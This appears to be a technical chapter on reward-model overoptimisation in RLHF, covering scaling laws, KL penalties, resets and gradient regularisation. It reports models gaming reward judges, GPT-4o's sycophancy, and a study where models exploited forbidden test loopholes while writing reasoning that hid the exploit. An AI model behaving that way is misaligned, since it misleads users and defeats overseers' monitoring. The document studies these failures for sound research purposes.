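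Later work suggests that a reward model's accuracy on existing responses poorly predicts how well it holds up in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. They then trained policies with an online form of direct preference optimisation, in which the judge compared new pairs of stories from the policy being trained.

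Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories than judges that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak, as scored by the same gold model. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of the run, an average of 130 Elo points against 60. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. At that step, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but one that had not yet been trained to judge, scored 542.

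These results depend heavily on the gold model, which also answered directly. When a different model compared stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the direct judge's highest-rated stories began with the same line. Few readers would call that good creative writing, yet the gold model rated the policy highly.

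### How much quality a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a rule in which the attainable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

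Their model gives each possible response an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of all responses relevant, and the starting policy chooses without knowing anything about their rewards. With M comparisons and an average KL divergence of at most K, no reward model or training method can achieve an average gain above

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

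The limit from KL divergence follows from the identity for the penalised objective in the discussion of value-based methods. With R measured from its average, the identity implies that for any positive number t,

gain ≤ K/t + (1/t) × ln(the average of exp(t × R) under the starting policy)

For normally distributed rewards, that average is at most exp(t²σ²/2), so the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

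The data limits the achievable reward because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only an average reward. The policy can do no better than pick the best response it has information about, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

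Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. If the comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) responses, they determine the full ranking, so the policy can choose the best relevant response. When the amount of data and the divergence are both large, the gain is then within a factor of about √2 of the limit. The same scaling holds if the label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

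Adding comparisons raises the data limit very slowly. With p set to 1, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from 4.17σ to 5.16σ, a gain of about 24% for a hundred times as many labels. The useful KL divergence rises from 8.7 to 13.3 nats. Optimising beyond that point can't raise the bound and may instead exploit errors in the learned reward. The theorem gives an upper bound on true reward but doesn't predict how far true reward will fall.

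To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled responses to 1,000 user prompts and made up to 300,000 comparisons from them. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, applied best-of-n at many values of n, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached. They also reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the best policy under a KL penalty.

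The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak gold reward as the number of comparisons M grew from 600 to 300,000. The values are R², so 1 is a perfect fit.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
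| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm is much weaker, because the plain logarithm has nearly the same shape over this range and fits almost as well. Statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm for the larger proxies trained on exact labels but could not distinguish the two for the smallest.

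The 24% figure also depends on p, which nobody has measured. If p were 1, the best-of-n divergence of 8.0 nats at the largest n would be the tighter limit once M passed about 1,500, and more data wouldn't raise the bound. The measured gains kept growing well beyond M = 1,500, so either p is much lower than 1 or real reward models learn much less from their data than the bound allows. If p were 0.005, the same hundredfold increase in data would raise the data limit by 53%.

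The independence assumption is another weakness, because real reward models can score an unseen response by its resemblance to others, and the theory represents this only loosely, through p. The experiment also added comparisons by adding new prompts, so it can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

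### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model, but it still overoptimises. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested it and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

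With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data don't favour either of the 2022 formulas.

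These methods learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so overoptimisation doesn't require fresh samples or policy gradients. The cause may differ somewhat from that in PPO, where the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates. In direct methods, the comparisons don't determine the probabilities of most possible responses, and training can shift probability towards poor ones without increasing its loss. A trained model's accuracy at ranking the human comparisons barely predicted the quality of its summaries. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality.

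### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Average quality can hide changes in particular behaviours. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study one of them, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let g be 1 for responses that agree with a false belief and 0 for the rest. Under the best policy with a KL penalty of strength β, the frequency of agreement changes by exactly

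covariance of g and exp(R/β) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses and Z is the average of exp(R/β). Agreement becomes more common if it goes with a high value of exp(R/β).

Suppose 20% of the starting policy's responses agree with the user's mistake, and the reward model scores each of them 0.1 higher than the others. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation without changing this bias. The best policy agrees 23% of the time with β at 0.5, 65% at 0.05, and 97% at 0.02.

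Average scores don't always show whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Exponential weighting gives the highest scores the most influence, so a few sycophantic responses with very high scores can outweigh many with low ones. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and the difference predicted the direction in which behaviour changed.

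### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it very sycophantic. The updated model praised weak ideas, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's fullest explanation of the GPT‑4o update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already said that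 it focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, standard evaluations looked good, and users liked the new model in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reports that test users were also more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the model felt off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and released the model anyway.

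The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured almost the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them. In Gao and colleagues' terms, the tests were closer to scoring with the proxy again than to scoring with the gold model.

The episode fits the theory well but isn't a controlled demonstration of it. OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, the KL divergence, the course of the training run or any comparison with a version trained without the user ratings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model improved at first and then deteriorated, as in the 2022 curves, or whether the new mixture of rewards favoured flattery from the first update. Stopping earlier could have preserved a better model in the first case but would only have reduced the damage in the second.

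The cause is also less certain than many summaries suggest. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and added that ChatGPT's memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal finding, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Lambert thinks the ratings outweighed the main rewards because reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve, but he presents this as an intuition.

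The published accounts also don't show how much of the sycophancy was new. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that sycophancy can appear well before preference training. They applied three sycophancy tests to three families of open models at each stage of training. After imitation training alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases, from 82% to 94% on a test of agreement with users' opinions, followed a stage that used verifiers and no human preferences.

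These results are evidence against the general claim that preference training causes sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the open models had at most 8 billion parameters and their preference stage used direct methods, without reinforcement learning on users' ratings.

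## Methods for limiting drift and what they achieve

One safeguard against errors in a learned reward is to keep the trained model close to its starting policy, usually with a KL penalty. Other methods limit the size of each update, steer training away from suspicious high scores, or correct the reward model itself.

### The KL penalty in practice

A KL penalty of strength β puts a limit on drift. If the trained policy scores higher than the reference once the penalty is subtracted, then

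KL ≤ (increase in expected reward) / β

With rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 keeps the divergence below 20 nats per response. A β of 0.001 allows up to 1,000 nats, which barely constrains the policy.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes how the first project to fine-tune language models on human preferences adjusted β automatically. The project set a target divergence, then raised β by up to 2% per update when divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% when divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds ended with about the same drift. Developers now mostly use a small fixed β or no penalty.

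Training estimates the divergence from rollouts. Let δ be the reference policy's probability of a sampled response divided by the current policy's. The common estimators are

k1 = −ln δ

k2 = ½ × (ln δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − ln δ

k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence when averaged over fresh samples, while the average of k2 only approximates it. Individual values of k1 can be negative and vary widely. k3 is never negative and usually varies less when the policies are close.

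Each estimator can go in the reward or in the loss. PPO typically subtracts β × k1 from the reward and treats it as a constant, like any other score. GRPO adds β × k3 to the loss and differentiates it directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, trace GRPO's choice to k3's reputation as an accurate estimator. However, training uses the gradient of the divergence, not its value, and for any estimator k that gradient has two parts:

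∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of (k × ∇ ln π)

The gradient of the expected KL estimate, k, has two parts. The first comes from the change in k for each sampled response, and the second from the change in how often the model gives each response. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the first part, and putting it in the reward captures only the second. For the estimator k1, the first part averages zero for the same reason a baseline's contribution does, so k1 gives the whole gradient when used in the reward and adds only noise when used in the loss.

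In the earlier example, training moved a choice between two answers from 50/50 to 90/10, a divergence of 0.368 nats. Raising the first answer's logit changes the log probabilities of the two answers at rates of 0.1 and −0.9, so the correct gradient is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) × 0.1 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) × (−0.9) = 0.198

A positive gradient means that the penalty lowers this logit, which brings the model back towards the reference. The table compares the five versions. The training results come from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), except the k2 result, which comes from Liu and colleagues.

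| Estimator and position | Average value | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 | Sometimes unstable |
| k2 in the loss | 0.285 | 0.198 | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 | Collapsed |

k2 is the only inaccurate estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct. Using k3 as a penalty in the reward pushes the model away from the reference. For example, if the reference gives two answers equal probability but the model now gives them 10% and 90%, the k3 penalty is 2.39 for the rarer answer and 0.14 for the other, so training makes the rarer answer rarer still. Shah and colleagues saw full or partial collapse with k3 in the reward at every penalty strength they tried, on a Qwen and a Llama model.

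GRPO puts the k3 estimate of the KL penalty in the loss, which gives a gradient with the right sign but the wrong size. This gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies exchanged. If a token has become 1,000 times more likely than under the reference, the coefficient on the gradient of its log-probability should be 6.9, but k3 gives 0.999. If it has become 1,000 times less likely, the coefficient should be −6.9, but k3 gives −999. The penalty is therefore weak against large increases in a token's probability, and a rare token can occasionally cause a huge update.

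Shah and colleagues found that, in fresh-sample training on mathematics, using k1 in the reward gave higher scores than using k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With both versions of the penalty, a smaller β gave higher scores.

Samples from an older policy add another error, because GRPO's KL penalty lacks the importance weight used in the rest of its update. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a corrected penalty. The paper's full method scored up to 6 points higher than DAPO on AIME, but it also changed the clipping rule and periodically updated the reference policy, so the correction may explain little of the gain.

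### Whether the penalty protects true quality

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in their 2022 experiments, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, the gold reward levelled off earlier, but at any given KL divergence it was the same as without one. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, because an unpenalised run halted at the same divergence would have reached the same gold reward.

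The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, as expected in theory, because it discourages changes that add drift without adding reward. The gold reward did not rise with it, so the extra proxy reward was all error. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they caution that the result may depend heavily on training settings.

Early stopping uses less memory than a KL penalty because it needs no reference model. It is hard to know when to stop, because that requires a measure of quality independent of the proxy reward. Choosing the KL penalty's coefficient β well requires the same kind of measure.

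Later results are more favourable to the KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on general instructions. They stopped each run early according to its win rate on training prompts. Models trained with a tuned KL penalty still had win rates 4 to 9 percentage points higher than those trained without one, so in this setting the penalty provided a benefit beyond that of early stopping.

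### Large reward errors at small KL

A small divergence limits how often the model's behaviour can change, but it does not limit the size of the reward errors when the behaviour does change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this matters when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

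Let q be the chance that the starting policy's response scores above some high threshold t. A new policy can raise that chance to p while keeping all other proportions the same. Its expected reward rises by roughly p × t or more, and when p is small its divergence is about

KL ≈ p × ln(p/q)

The proof sets p = c/t for a constant c. As t grows, the gain stays at least c. The divergence shrinks to zero because ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t when the tail is heavy. The table shows this for q = 1/t³ and c = 10.

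| Threshold t | Chance at the start | New chance | KL divergence | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 nats | About 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | About 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | About 15 |

In the last row, 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are the same as before, so true quality has hardly changed. Increasing c can make the gain in proxy reward arbitrarily large.

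Light tails prevent this. If q were e⁻ᵗ, a gain of 10 would require nearly 10 nats of drift at any high threshold. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(R/β), which splits into one factor for quality and another for error. If the light-tailed error is also independent of quality and the average of each factor is finite, quality has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward, and the error only adds drift.

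To see whether learned rewards have light or heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one they found in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out worse exploits.

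If reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline in the 2022 experiments must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on response quality, so that some of the features a reward model overrates make responses worse.

The theorem proves only that bad policies with little drift exist. Training may not find them, because a policy gradient would first have to sample the one-in-a-trillion response. A reward with a fixed range also rules out the extreme case. With scores between 0 and 1, for example, raising the expected reward by 0.1 requires at least 0.02 nats of drift. But capping a reward can distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap.

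### Why verifier-based training dropped the penalty

When a program checks the answers, a KL penalty guards against a smaller risk but has the same drawback. In this setting, Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.1% to 44.2%.

Lambert reports that developers of reasoning models often removed the KL penalty to speed up learning. GLM-5 and recent Kimi models were also trained without one, and the Kimi recipes have no reference policy. The penalty still helps some runs. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on questions about the layout of scenes collapsed easily without a penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented the collapse. The paper suggests that this may be specific to such questions.

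For agents, the more pressing problem is distance from the policy that generated the samples. Long episodes, stale rollouts and differences between the training and inference engines all increase it. *Tmax* (2026) presents a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. According to Lambert, who worked on it, instability grew once episodes passed 10 turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Shah and colleagues had better results on Countdown with a β of 0.005. Asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty became stable both with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

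PPO's clipping already limits distance from the sampling policy, but the importance ratio can be a poor measure of that distance. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far outside the usual limits, even though only about a thousandth of the probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves nearly a fifth of the probability, but the ratio is 0.81, just inside the limits. The KL divergence from the sampling policy to the new one, computed only over whether the model picks that token, is about 0.0009 nats in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

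Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore designed DPPO to limit the change in probability instead of the ratio. In its simplest form, DPPO masks a token if the token's probability has already moved by more than a set amount and the update would move it further. It still uses the ratio to decide whether an update would move the probability further, an inconsistency that *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) aims to remove. GLM-5 and Kimi also mask tokens on which the two policies differ too much. Like clipping, these rules don't limit total drift.

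### Resetting the reference policy

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model eventually stops the trained model from improving. Reference resets periodically replace the reference with the current model, so the penalty applies only to changes since the last reset. In theory, i rounds that each reach the optimum at penalty strength β lead to the same policy as one round at strength β/i, so resets should be no better than a weaker penalty.

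Ackermann and colleagues tested this by training models to summarise Reddit posts. As in the 2022 experiments, they used a large reward model as the gold standard. They also used it to score the final summaries against human-written ones.

| Model | Before training | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
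| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models considerably. On Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resets, so the path of training matters as well as its theoretical end point. After each reset in that run, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did the proxy's error on the model's current summaries. The team concludes that runs should continue for some time after the reward stops rising, so training with resets takes a lot of compute.

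### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues then aimed for the same effect directly. If a reward model gives very different scores to two nearly identical responses, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy that relies on such a narrow peak in the reward is fragile, since a small change to its parameters loses much of the reward. Gradient regularisation favours broader peaks by maximising

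expected proxy reward − γ × (length of the policy gradient)²

where γ sets the strength. At each step, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and computes it again on the same rollouts. The difference shows how to make the gradient smaller. This lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step took only about 1% longer.

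The table shows results for Qwen2.5 models. The instruction scores are win rates against reference responses. GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. The GSM8K scores are true accuracy, and the training reward came from either a program or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model.

| Task and model size | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
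|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | – | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | – | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | – | 41.0% |
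| GSM8K, model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | – | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward but hurt when a program did. Gradient regularisation helped in every case. With no limit on drift, the smaller model learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient grew as this began, so its size might serve as a warning.

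Such a warning would miss broad, smooth errors. A reward model that slightly overrates longer responses across the whole range of lengths has no narrow peak to avoid, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such an error. Their theory also assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. The largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters. When they repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment with new reward models, resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

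### Retraining the reward model on fresh samples

A more direct remedy is to collect new judgements on the current model's responses and retrain the reward model. On-policy sampling shows where those judgements are needed, because a reward-model error starts to matter when the model begins producing the affected responses, roughly in proportion to how often it produces them.

If a reward model overrates a habit that people dislike, correcting the error requires comparisons in which only one response has the habit. When the habit appears in one of every 1,000 responses from the starting policy, about two of 1,000 random pairs qualify. If training raises its frequency to 20%, about 320 of 1,000 new pairs from the trained policy qualify, so labeling new responses is a far more efficient way to find the error than labeling more old ones.

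When 99% of responses share a habit, only about 20 pairs in 1,000 contain one response with the habit and one without it. Developers therefore need to collect labels before a habit takes over, or compare new responses with older ones. Keeping the old comparisons in the training data also helps prevent the reward model from forgetting what it learned from them.

Retraining works only if the judges recognise the flaw. For example, adding more of the user ratings that went into the sycophantic GPT-4o update could have made the sycophancy worse. Repeated labelling is also expensive, which is why Ackermann and colleagues looked for alternatives. They did not include retraining in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten gradient regularisation.

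### Two unexpected findings

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious offline training made later reward exploitation worse. They trained Qwen3-14B on stored comparisons using direct preference optimisation at three penalty strengths, then trained each version online on GSM8K problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the proxy reward had risen more from its starting value than true accuracy had. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

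The evidence is weak because three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The online penalty also depended on the offline one, so the versions differed in both stages. The proposed explanation is that a strong penalty makes the model's output less varied, but variety was almost the same in all three versions, and the paper's derivation implies that a stronger penalty increases it. The gap between proxy and true reward was also negative for most of training, reaching −3 million in one run, which suggests that the starting reward was too close to zero to divide by. The result justifies testing whether a cautious starting point helps, but it doesn't show that one does harm.

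There is better support for the other finding, that a KL penalty can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to what its code does. In June 2026, the Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute reported training models that write out their reasoning before answering on programming problems so hard that they solved fewer than 2% at first. The tests had three known loopholes, which the prompt described and told the models not to use. The models learned to use them with or without a KL penalty, but with the penalty, their reasoning was more likely to describe an honest attempt while the code exploited a loophole. This happened in all three runs with a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. In a single comparison with a Qwen model of the same size, the share of such unfaithful reasoning was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

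This probably happens because the reference model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages reasoning that mentions it. The loopholes are simple enough to exploit without mentioning them, so a model can collect the full reward and stay closer to the reference by leaving the exploit out of its reasoning. In this case, limiting drift made the exploit harder to notice but did not stop it.

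Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved unfaithful reasoning. A small reward deduction for unfaithful reasoning nearly eliminated it, but the models that reasoned openly about cheating showed about three times as much misbehaviour on other tests. The team calls the work preliminary. The same three loopholes worked on every problem, and another language model judged faithfulness. The effect might not appear with exploits that require written reasoning. It is also unclear how many leading developers still use a KL penalty.

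### What each method bounds

| Method | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and divergence masks | Distance from the sampling policy in each batch | Small steps add up |
| KL penalty | Distance from a fixed reference | The reward can be wrong nearby |
| Early stopping | Total drift, by ending the run | The best stopping point is unknown |
| Reference resets | Distance from the latest reference | Total drift can keep growing |
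| Gradient regularisation | Reliance on narrow peaks in the reward | Broad errors remain |
| Retraining the reward model | Reward error on current responses | Judges may share the error |

Only the last method targets the reward's error across all the responses the model now gives. If the average error is at most 0.1 on both the starting model's responses and the current model's, a proxy gain of 1 means a true gain of at least 0.8, however far the model has drifted. Checking that the error is this small requires trustworthy judgements of fresh samples, even if developers never use those judgements to retrain the reward model.
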